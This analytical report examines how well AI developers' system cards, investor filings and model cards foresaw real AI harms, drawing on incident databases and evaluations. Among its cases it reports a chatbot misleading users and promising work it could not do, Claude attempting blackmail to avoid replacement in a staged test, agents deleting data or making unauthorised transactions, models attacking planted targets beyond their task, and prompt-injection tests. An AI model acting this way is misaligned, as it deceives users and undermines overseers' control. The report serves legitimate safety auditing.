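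Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. One user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, and when the user objected, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. Another user asked for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet, and the program deleted whole rows without warning. In a third case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

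Few of these cases would make the news, and some hardly count as harm. In one, ChatGPT kept ending its messages with the same question. The method is therefore better for finding unexpected behaviour than for measuring damage.

The search also misses many breaches. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a breach, compared with 1% of the rest. Even a search that found every breach in the conversations where mood worsened would then find only about a tenth of all breaches. Sheahan does not publish the real percentages, so outsiders can't do this calculation for ChatGPT. The search covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

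A more basic problem is that users may show no distress during a harmful conversation, for example when they enjoy being flattered or when a fraudster gets a convincing script. OpenAI's judges did catch ChatGPT helping to write what looked like a romance scam, but only because the user's messages pleading for money sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. The gap is serious because most victims in the incidents studied by Li and colleagues had not used the system.

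The judges also make mistakes. OpenAI tested them on conversations that human experts had labelled, and newer models were better than older ones at finding real problems without raising false alarms. The test contained more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so a larger share of alarms could be false in real use.

### Misuse reports, courts and regulators

Developers also publish figures on misuse, such as how many accounts they have banned. These can reveal abuse that no journalist would see, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that they partly reflect how much a company spends on detection. If bans double, abuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. A ban may also have stopped someone before any harm occurred. An auditor can reasonably use these figures to show that a type of misuse exists, but not to rank companies by safety.

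Court filings often give names, dates and a detailed account of how the harm came about, which makes it easier to check whether a developer had foreseen that pathway. Paeth and colleagues mention a specialised Database of AI Litigation. The main drawback is that a complaint gives only one side's account, and a settlement may leave it unproven. Victims also need money and someone to sue, and a defendant is hard to find if an anonymous stranger made the deepfake.

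Reports to regulators could eventually be the best source, because companies must file them whether or not the press covers an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, and that outsiders cannot analyse incidents recorded only inside a company. The EU's reporting duty covers serious incidents, so it will reveal little about minor but common harms. The reports go to officials, so outside auditors will benefit only if the officials publish them.

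### Slow and diffuse harms

None of these sources captures gradual harm well. AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires a "sudden" event, and loneliness or a decline in critical thinking rarely begins with one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. It concludes that the records probably under-count dependence on AI, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems. None of the records contains a child's own account, because each came through a journalist, a regulator or another third party.

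Harm spread thinly over many people is also hard to record. A recommendation system might slightly worsen inequality across a whole country even if no individual could show that it had harmed them. In 2024 the editors of the AI Incident Database said they included harms to society as a whole but found them very difficult to analyse. The 2026 guide normally treats aggregate claims as "issues" rather than incidents if editors cannot trace them to identifiable events or a bounded episode, so an auditor who counts only incidents will miss these harms.

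These gaps can make a developer's foresight look better or worse than it was. In the earlier invented example, Developer A had named 6 of the 10 harms that occurred, a recall of 60%. If the databases missed two slow harms that A had not named either, its true recall was 6 of 12, or 50%. But if the two missed harms were the risks A had named that seemed not to have happened, its recall was 8 of 12, or 67%, and all of its warnings had come true.

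## What share of harms was named beforehand, and whether it is rising

No published study appears to have counted how many of the harms from frontier models were named beforehand in the models' system cards. The best available figure comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told their investors. In 44.8% of cases, a company had named the type of risk before the incident. For incidents since the start of 2023, the share is 57%, about twice what it was before, but much of the rise probably comes from companies listing more risks rather than foreseeing them better.

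*The AI Model Risk Catalog* uses documents closer to system cards, but it doesn't match individual warnings to individual incidents, so it can't show what share of harms was named beforehand.

### Warnings written for investors

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains that US securities law requires every public company to file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a section called "Risk Factors", the company must describe its material risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold its shares. Companies update these risks in their quarterly reports if they change significantly. A company that misleads investors in these documents can face legal penalties.

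These filings are dated, compulsory and regular, so an auditor can usually establish what a company had told the public before an incident. That is harder with system cards, which developers publish whenever they release a model and in whatever form they prefer.

### How the researchers matched warnings to incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, merged the duplicates, and got 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. For each incident, they identified the companies that had supplied or deployed the AI system. In 6,771 incidents, none of those companies filed with the SEC. Another 329 lacked a suitable filing from before or after the incident, which left 1,901.

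They then cut the filings into passages, each consisting of a sentence that mentions AI and the sentences on either side. A language model labelled every incident and passage using the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. Of the 7,495 passages in the risk sections, only 2,367 named a harm that AI could cause. The rest treated AI as a business matter, such as a source of competition. The model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. (Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.92 and 0.89.)

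A warning matched an incident if both had the same risk type. The researchers first checked the filings that were current when the incident began, then the company's next annual or quarterly report. At the second check, a company also got credit if it had reported the incident itself. If several companies were involved, a warning from any one of them was enough.

This gives four possible outcomes:

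| | Named in the next filing | Not named in the next filing |
|---|---|---|
| **Named before the incident** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) |
| **Not named before the incident** | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Gemini's message to the student counts as covered because Alphabet had already warned investors about harmful content and kept the warning afterwards. My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, is an eventually disclosed case. In August 2023 it posted a meaningless two-tone image as a public story, which alarmed some users. Snap had named no AI harm in its annual report that February, but in its October report it warned that its AI products might not work as intended.

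One of the missed incidents happened at an Amazon warehouse in 2018, when a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the incident named no AI harm. In the seven dropped cases, companies had removed the warnings because they had settled a lawsuit or because a temporary arrangement had ended.

Companies named the risk beforehand in 852 incidents, or 44.8% (top row of the table). The researchers describe the half that companies missed as never disclosed, which is slightly too strong, because they checked only as far as the next filing. A company that added the risk two years later would still count as having missed it.

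The 44.8% may also be a little high. Companies had named 42% of the risks in time where the records showed when the harm began, and 48% where the researchers had to use the date in the database. The two groups of incidents may differ in other ways, but a date later than the start of the harm can only raise the share counted as named in time.

### Technical faults and harms to society

The average combines very different results for different kinds of harm. The researchers grouped three of the 24 risk types as "system failures": false or misleading information, systems that don't work reliably, and attacks on the AI system. They grouped three others as "social system harms": damage to the shared information a society relies on; disinformation and mass surveillance; and the concentration of power.

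Companies named the risk type for 67% of system failures and 2% of social system harms. These figures include risks that companies added afterwards. Counting only earlier warnings, which is the fairer test of foresight, lowers the figures to 62% and 1%.

Most other harms fall in between. Companies missed 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation of particular people, and 55–64% of those involving privacy, employment, toxic content, discrimination or unsafe use. They also did worse the more widely the harm spread, missing 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

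Allmendinger and colleagues think the explanation is mostly financial. A person whose data a company has leaked can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, and any of these could matter to an investor. Hardly anyone can sue a company for making public debate worse. This is plausible, but the researchers observed only what companies disclosed, not what each harm cost the companies. Fraud also fits the explanation only loosely, because the victims of deepfake adverts on Facebook mostly bear the losses, rather than Meta.

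Companies' records vary just as much. Tesla had named the risk type before 93% of its incidents, because it had warned investors for years about crashes involving its driver-assistance features. The figure was 44% for Alphabet and 41% for Meta. The eight companies with the most disclosed incidents averaged 54%, and the other 137 averaged 17%. The share was much higher for companies that supplied the AI system (58%) than for those that only used somebody else's (24%), perhaps because suppliers knew more about how it could fail.

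### The shuffling test

A long list of risks will match more incidents than a short one, whether or not the company thought carefully about any of them. This could have produced the gap between system failures and social harms by accident if the system failures had happened mostly at companies with long lists.

To check, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year 1,000 times. Suppose a company has four incidents in a year, two of false answers and two of disinformation, and warns only about false answers in its filing. Only the two false-answer incidents match the filing. After shuffling, each of the four has an even chance of being labelled a false answer, so on average one incident from each original pair matches.

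In the real data, developers had named the risk type before 62% of system failures and 1% of social harms, a gap of 61 percentage points. Shuffling the data gave 54% and 29%, so differences between companies and years could explain a gap of only about 25 points. The pattern also holds within individual companies. Alphabet had named the risk type before 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms, and Microsoft before 60% and none.

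The shuffled data matched 45% of all incidents, the same as the real data. This agreement is almost automatic, so it doesn't show that companies' warnings are no better than chance. In the example above, two of the four incidents match both before and after shuffling, because moving the labels doesn't change how many of them appear in the filing. The test therefore rules out one explanation of the gap, but it doesn't show whether companies are any good at foreseeing their own harms. Swapping filings between similar companies would test whether each company's own warnings fit its incidents better than its competitors' warnings do. The researchers do not report such a test.

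### Broader categories, better scores

How many harms a company appears to have named depends heavily on how similar the warning and the incident have to be. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the match with the repository's seven broad domains in place of its 24 risk types. They then repeated it again, giving credit if the company had named any AI harm at all. The second column below follows from their counts:

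| What counts as a match | Named beforehand | Missed | System failures missed | Social harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24) | 45% | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 53% | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 71% | 26% | 20% | 33% |

If harms are grouped into seven domains instead of 24 types, the share of social harms counted as foreseen is much higher, even though the filings are the same. One domain, misinformation, includes both false answers and damage to the shared information environment, so a company that had warned only that its chatbot might be inaccurate would get credit for foreseeing the decline of a country's news media. The researchers chose the 24 types because any coarser grouping combines harms that companies treat differently, which seems right.

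The last row gives an upper limit on the share of harms named beforehand. Even under the most generous rule possible, companies missed a quarter of the incidents because they had said nothing about AI harming anyone.

The share is lower if only specific warnings count. In the sample of 94 covered incidents described earlier, one AI model classified 46 of the matching warnings as specific, and the other classified 51 as specific. If the sample is typical, companies gave a specific warning before about 22–24% of all incidents. Tesla gave more than half of the 46 warnings, so the share for chatbots is presumably lower.

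The same filings can give a share of foreseen harms anywhere from under a quarter to nearly three-quarters, depending on the matching rule. Anyone who quotes a share should therefore state the rule used.

### The share has risen

The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it is an imperfect measure of foresight, because a company can lower the share by adding a risk to its next filing after the harm has happened.

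The appendix has a better series, which counts only warnings in place when the incident began. Companies improved on this measure too, naming the risk type in time for 28% of incidents before 2023 (222 of 790) and 57% from 2023 on (630 of 1,111).

The earlier figure mostly reflects harms involving cars. Tesla had been warning investors about unreliable systems and unsafe use since February 2016, and these two risk types account for most of the harms that companies named in time before 2023. From 2016 to 2019, every system failure that companies disclosed involved Tesla. Companies had hardly mentioned the risks that people now associate with chatbots in their filings.

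Companies have improved at very different rates on different harms:

| Harm | Missed earlier | Missed later |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since) |

The number of missed incidents has not fallen either. It stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, while disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026. These counts also depend on how much people use AI and how closely journalists follow it.

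### More foresight or longer lists?

A company can raise the share of harms it has named by thinking harder about its products or by copying a longer list of risks into its filing. The share alone doesn't show which it did. In the invented example of Developers A and B, the developer that named all 40 conceivable risks had perfect recall, but its system card was uninformative.

The timing mainly suggests that companies' lists of risks grew longer. At the end of 2022, only 13% of the companies in the study named at least one AI harm. Two years later 46% did, and by the third quarter of 2026 the share had reached 57%. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to name a risk type. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, and 27% in the first three months of 2024, during the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only one company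 had named AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons as a risk by the end of 2022, but 45% had by late 2026.

Companies in many lines of business added many of the same risks to their filings at about the same time. If each company had been studying its own systems, the risks should have appeared at different times, depending on what the company sold. New laws may have contributed, since the EU and the US both introduced AI rules in 2023 and 2024, and the data cannot separate their effects from ChatGPT's. The researchers conclude that companies' warnings reflect the risks people associate with AI in general more than the companies' own incidents.

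Companies don't seem to have been reacting directly to their own failures. Only 6% of the 972 additions came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company, while 98% came after an incident of that type at another company. Such incidents are now so common that the 98% figure doesn't show that companies learned from one another. But companies almost never named a type of harm before it had happened somewhere, and a developer deserves less credit for predicting a harm that its competitors have already caused.

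The wording of the warnings also suggests that companies are mostly listing general risks. A single sentence that lists many risks can match hundreds of incidents. Alphabet, whose warnings were mostly general, was involved in 165 of the 307 system failures that companies disclosed from 2024 to 2026.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found something similar in the annual reports of UK companies. The share mentioning AI as a risk grew roughly fifteen-fold between 2020 and 2025, to 41.2%. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports were substantive, meaning they described a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. That is more than in 2020, when almost none were, but the substantive share of reports mentioning an AI risk stayed near 10% throughout, so the typical warning hasn't become more informative.

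Cybersecurity provides a discouraging precedent. Earlier research reviewed by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that warned investors about security breaches were more likely to suffer them later, so the warnings were informative. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to mention cybersecurity whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the link with later breaches weakened.

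Companies are probably not just listing every possible harm. Even in 2026, no more than 2% of them named any of the three social system harms, though adding disinformation would have taken only a few words. They seem to choose harms based on what could cost them money.

A direct test of foresight would measure precision as well as recall. For each company and year, an auditor could compare how often named risks led to an incident with how often unnamed ones did. If named risks were three times as likely as unnamed ones to lead to an incident in 2020, but only slightly more likely in 2026, companies would have been lengthening their lists without learning much. Allmendinger and colleagues don't report precision, but they have released their data, so someone could calculate it now. Until someone does, the rise from 28% to 57% is good evidence that companies name more risks, but weak evidence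 that they foresee more.

### What investor filings leave out

For readers interested in frontier models, the study's most serious limitation is its sample of companies. It excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they don't file with the SEC, which leaves only Google's parent, Alphabet, among the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, and many of these involve cars, warehouse robots or advertising systems.

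The sample also contains too little misuse. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample. In nearly half of the misuse cases, the records list no company that supplied or used the AI system, so there is no filing to check. Failures of the AI system itself are overrepresented, at 30% of the sample compared with 13% of all incidents. A more typical mix could raise or lower the share foreseen, since companies foresee fraud fairly well and disinformation extremely badly.

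The researchers also tested whether leaving out the suppliers of components, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product, had affected their results. Including these suppliers added 53 incidents and barely changed the results. This is mildly reassuring, but again the researchers could learn nothing from it about models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A company's silence towards investors is also poor evidence that it failed to foresee a harm. Amazon had named the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. Both companies employ many people who know that robots break things and that voice assistants mishear. A more likely explanation is that a single accident is too small to matter to shareholders of companies this large. Google is a clearer case because it had named the risk to media pluralism in its EU assessment before the Turkish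 news sites lost their readers. Its filings didn't name that risk, so the incident counts as missed.

Writing for investors also affects the warnings that companies do include. In 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company had named at some point, the relevant passages mentioned harm only to the company itself, through fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation. Such warnings pass the weakest test of foresight because they name the risk type, but they fail the next test because they don't identify who else would suffer.

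System cards have a different purpose from 10-Ks, so the share of harms they name could easily be higher or lower. It could be higher because they discuss harm to users at much greater length. It could be lower because they usually describe one model, and many harms arise from the product around it or from what people do with the output.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* covers documents that developers write about particular models, which makes it closer to system cards in one respect. Its source is Hugging Face, a website where anyone from a large company to a student can publish an AI model. In July 2024 the site held 461,181 model cards. The researchers used software to find the sections on risks and a language model to extract each risk mentioned, which gave 37,401 mentions. They then sorted these into the same seven domains and did the same with 869 incidents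 from the AI Incident Database:

| Domain | Share of developers' warnings | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

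Malicious use stands out because it made up 22% of the recorded harms but only 4% of the warnings. Most of those harms were fraud, scams or manipulation of particular people. When developers did mention a relevant risk, they were often too vague to help. One card for a text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". That could lead to a deepfake scam, such as the one that cost immigrants in Canada thousands of dollars, but it could equally lead to many other things.

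The table doesn't show what share of misuse harms developers foresaw, because it doesn't match incidents to warnings. Suppose that 22 of 100 incidents involve misuse, all caused by a single popular image generator, and that 4 of 100 warnings are about misuse. It doesn't follow that developers foresaw 4 of every 22 misuse harms, or about a fifth. The image generator's developer had named all 22 harms if the model's card carried one of the four warnings, but no developer had named any of them if all four warnings were on the cards of other models.

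The warnings and the incidents also come from different sources. The incidents include the Amazon warehouse robot and a Google image search that showed a Barbie doll as the first female chief executive, and no one would expect to find a warning about either on Hugging Face. Unlike those who matched investor filings, the researchers didn't check whether a warning came before an incident.

Copying distorts the percentages further. Of the cards with a risk section, 96% had text identical to another card's, and the comparison counts every copy. One widely copied paragraph about bias could therefore add thousands of mentions to the first row. The table still shows that developers tend to concentrate on faults they can find by running the model themselves, and say little about how others might misuse it.

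Model cards on Hugging Face also show no sign that developers are warning people more often. The share of cards with any risk section fell from 17% in October 2022 to 14% in July 2024. About 85% of the 2024 risk sections contained nothing of substance, and in nearly 53,000 of them the developer had left the site's template text unchanged. The share of cards that described an actual risk fell from at least 13% to about 2% over the same period.

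This probably doesn't mean the same developers became more careless. The number of cards grew fourteen-fold in under two years, and many of the new models were adaptations of existing ones, whose makers may have assumed the original card was enough. Frontier developers have much larger safety teams and more to lose, so their cards may well have followed a different trend. Coverage in the remaining cards also improved somewhat. Malicious use rose from about 1% of the distinct risks in 2022 to about 4% two years later, which the researchers link to the growing number of models that handle images, sound and video as well as text.

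## How the risks listed in system cards changed from 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers' system cards grew longer and now report far more tests, while model cards on Hugging Face became less detailed. But developers wrote many of the new tests only after the harms they test for had happened.

### What OpenAI warned about in March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* groups the risks it explored under twelve headings. Some concern the model's answers: hallucinations, harmful content, bias, disinformation, privacy, and help with weapons or cyberattacks. Others concern effects the model might have on people and companies, such as users trusting it too much, workers losing their jobs, or AI companies cutting corners on safety to keep up with one another. The remaining two cover risky "emergent" behaviours, such as seeking power, and unexpected effects when the model is connected to other systems.

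The evidence in the GPT-4 system card varied a lot from risk to risk. In OpenAI's tests for hallucinations, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the previous model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding information when summarising or working from a given text. Outside cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some security flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather money and computing power without human help, and concluded that it couldn't. For the effects on jobs and on competition between companies, OpenAI relied on published research and forecasters.

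OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for this work, mainly from fields such as law, healthcare, economics, chemistry and cybersecurity. It acknowledged that its recruitment probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. The card's weak points were consistent with that bias. The card mentioned flattery only in a footnote, as a tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer. Its discussion of "overreliance" covered people missing errors or losing skills. OpenAI advised developers not to imply that the model was human, but it didn't discuss users becoming emotionally attached to it.

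### Longer conversations and agents

The next cards added risks as the products changed. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, concentrates on voice. OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to its entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The card also discusses effects on society, including emotional reliance, which it lists as a topic for further study.

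Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reflects the move to agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions on a web page could hijack the model. It also reported that, in a staged scenario, Claude often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic published this risk before anyone had recorded it in ordinary use.

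By 2026, agents took up a large part of the system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how quickly scores for resisting prompt injection rose. On attacks hidden in search results and the output of other software, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 42% in late 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, scored 91% in July 2026. OpenAI retired that test as too easy two months later, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on a newer automated test.

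An outside security company, Gray Swan, got a more worrying result when it tried 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% figure is probably the more useful of the two results because real attackers can usually try more than once.

OpenAI also put its models in simulated workplaces with email, project-management and sales software, and gave them ambiguous instructions. When given no policy on when to ask permission, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases, most often an unauthorised transaction. The rate for Astra was 3.4%. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates are weak evidence of how often customers encounter these outcomes.

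### Did the warning or the harm come first?

The table below compares seven types of harm with the system cards for the flagship models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and with OpenAI's addenda. It leaves out Google's model cards for Gemini. It includes harms from any developer's products and measures the gaps by month.

| Harm | First of these cards to name it | First to test for it | Early documented harm | Gap |
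|---|---|---|---|---|
| False legal citations | GPT-4, March 2023, as false answers in general | GPT-4, in general | Lawyers in New York file invented cases, March 2023 | Same month |
| Suicide and self-harm | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 | Death of a Character.AI user, February 2024 | Named and tested 11 months before |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-4o, August 2024 | GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | The same death | Named 6 months after, tested 20 months after |
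| Delusions and mania | GPT-5, August 2025, as emotional distress | GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | Press reports about ChatGPT users, May 2025 | Named 3 months after, tested 5 months after |
| Prompt injection | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Hard to date, since many public cases are researchers' demonstrations | Unclear |
| Destructive actions by agents | GPT-5.6, July 2026, or earlier | GPT-5.6, or earlier | Replit's coding agent deletes a company's database, July 2025 | Up to 12 months after |
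| AI-run cyberattacks | GPT-4, March 2023, as help for hackers | GPT-4 | Spying campaign run largely by Claude, September 2025 | Named and tested 30 months before |

Other cards could change some of these dates. For instance, OpenAI tested its browsing agent Operator for prompt injection in January 2025, and says that cards before GPT-5.6 also included its test for destructive actions. An earlier case of harm would shorten a lead or lengthen a lag.

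Two of the seven have a clear lead, but both are less impressive than they look. In 2023 OpenAI described a person using GPT-4 for parts of an attack, such as writing a phishing email. In the 2025 campaign, which Anthropic disclosed that November, Claude did most of the hacking itself. OpenAI had named the type of risk but described a different pathway. It had also judged, probably correctly, that GPT-4 wasn't much use for the hard parts, but such judgements can quickly become outdated. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. In September it rated Astra at "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. Attacks had already happened by then. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) mentions recent AI-driven cyberattacks involving OpenAI's earlier tools.

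The lead on self-harm has a different weakness. For GPT-4, OpenAI measured how often the model gave self-harm advice in reply to prompts written to elicit it. The Florida boy who died had talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months, and a test of single prompts would not have found whatever went wrong there. His death appears in the table under both self-harm and emotional reliance. An auditor would count it as foreseen by the industry if they classified it as self-harm, but not if they classified it as emotional reliance.

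OpenAI's warning about false answers and the harm from false legal citations came at almost the same time. On 1 March 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, the New York lawyers filed citations to cases invented by an older version of ChatGPT. The story became news only in May. OpenAI was mostly right about how such harm arises. It warned that people would stop checking a model that was usually right, so false answers could become more dangerous as models became more accurate. But it expected the problem to be worst where users lacked expertise, and these users were lawyers.

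The three harms with clear lags all build up over a long conversation or a series of actions, which fits the gap that Rauh and colleagues found in earlier evaluations. Hardly anybody was using agents in March 2023, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not testing then whether one would delete a database. Not testing for emotional reliance is harder to excuse, because people were already talking to chatbots for company and Weidinger and colleagues had warned about it in 2022.

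### Tests that developers add after a harm

Astra's card contains an unusually well-documented example of a test that followed an incident. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's models were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face. The incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag.

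OpenAI later took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the software that ran the test, where the model was not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on the planted flags 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to imitate this test, which makes the result more informative, but it warns that the test covers only two planted targets.

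OpenAI tested whether agents on separate tasks would try to find and contact each other, a second behaviour it had observed around the incident. It gave each model a browsing task with no internet connection and a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

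These are good tests, and customers are better off because OpenAI ran them. But they aren't evidence of foresight, because OpenAI learned about this type of risk from an incident. If another agent attacks systems outside its task in 2027, an auditor will still find the risk type in Astra's card and count the harm as named beforehand.

When developers add observed harms to their next system card, their recall can rise sharply even if they predict no new harms. In an invented example, ten types of harm follow a model's release, and the developer had named five of them, so its recall is 50%. It adds the other five to its next card. The following year, the same ten types recur, along with two new ones that it hadn't named. Its recall rises to 10 of 12, or 83%, because it added harms it had already seen, but its recall for the new types is 0 of 2.

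An auditor can avoid this by scoring the first occurrence of each type of harm separately from the repeats. The first score measures foresight, and the second measures whether the developer remembers what went wrong. The second matters too, since most harms in any year are repeats.

### Errors that users report

OpenAI has used users' complaints to test its models since at least GPT-4. For that model, it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used these to measure hallucinations and train the model to avoid them.

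OpenAI's 2026 system cards have a section on "cases flagged by users". OpenAI takes conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer. It then counts how often the new model's answers contain any error and how often they repeat the error the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones much less often. Astra improved substantially on both measures.

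The method is attractive because the questions come from real use and nobody at OpenAI had to imagine them. But users can only flag errors they notice, so the method misses the errors that do the most harm. The New York lawyers believed the invented cases they had cited were real, so they would have had nothing to report until the other side's lawyers looked for those cases.

Choosing cases this way can also make the new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On 1,000 questions that the old model got wrong, the new one will get only about 100 wrong, so it will look ten times better. In practice models tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would be smaller. It disappears if the flagged errors came from a third model. OpenAI says only that the errors came from its "prior models", so readers cannot tell how much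 of the improvement is real. The same problem affects its "Production Benchmarks", which it built from conversations that its existing models had handled badly.

OpenAI warns readers not to treat any of these scores as rates in ordinary use. An auditor can therefore take the section as good evidence that OpenAI knows about a type of error, but can't rely on it to judge how common the error is.

### How mental health became a standard test

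The mental health tests show in the most detail how use of the models shaped later testing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said in the system card that it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. It updated ChatGPT on 3 October and published the first results on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 mental health experts had helped, over three times as many as OpenAI said it had engaged on all of GPT-4's risks. By OpenAI's measure, the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

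In November, OpenAI added emotional reliance and conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania to its baseline pre-release tests. It had promised them in a system card three months earlier. The tests mostly used long conversations seeded with bad behaviour from past models. OpenAI described them as close to a worst case and also reported early measurements from live traffic, which is needed to measure how common a problem is.

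The seeded conversations were fixed in advance, so a model's own replies could not make things worse over many turns. In the 2026 cards, a simulated user responds to what the model says, and OpenAI checks every reply instead of just the last one. In September, OpenAI introduced a broader benchmark, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies and neglected everyday problems such as stress or a difficult relationship. Five weeks later, the benchmark had its own section in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the smaller model GPT-6.1 Terra.

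An independent evaluation suggests that developers could have found these problems earlier. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published a test of 77 model versions released since May 2024. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users, many of them suicidal, psychotic or manic, and used automated judges to look for 14 kinds of behaviour. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 69–82% of the relevant conversations, compared with about 2–36% for the newest models.

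At rates that high, even a small test of this kind before release would probably have revealed the problem. The simulation did not depend on any discovery made since 2024. Developers either had not thought of testing for the problem or were not convinced it was worth the effort. Transluce did have some benefit of hindsight, because it knew about the real cases and used data on real conversations to make its simulated users more realistic. It also had to test the older models through the API, and they may have behaved differently in the apps that most people used.

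### Comparing OpenAI's cards with Anthropic's

GPT-4's system card is about 60 pages long, including its appendices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, is 319 pages long. Counting the harms each card names would favor the longer one, so it would be fairer to compare cards published around the same time and to count separately the risks the developer reports testing for.

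Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on new models about equally often. Anthropic published three cards in twelve weeks in 2026: one for Fable 5 on 9 June, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI published its documents on GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra about eight weeks apart, on 9 July, 3 September and 26 October. It also issues many smaller documents. Of the eight recent documents listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, three are system cards, one is a model card for an image classifier, and four are addenda or updates.

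Addenda make it harder to count the risks that developers list. GPT-6.1 Terra has only an addendum, so an auditor who didn't also read Astra's card could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had stopped worrying about a risk covered there. Anthropic's full cards can also rely on earlier assessments. Its case for Opus 5 rests partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. An auditor should read each document together with the earlier ones it relies on.

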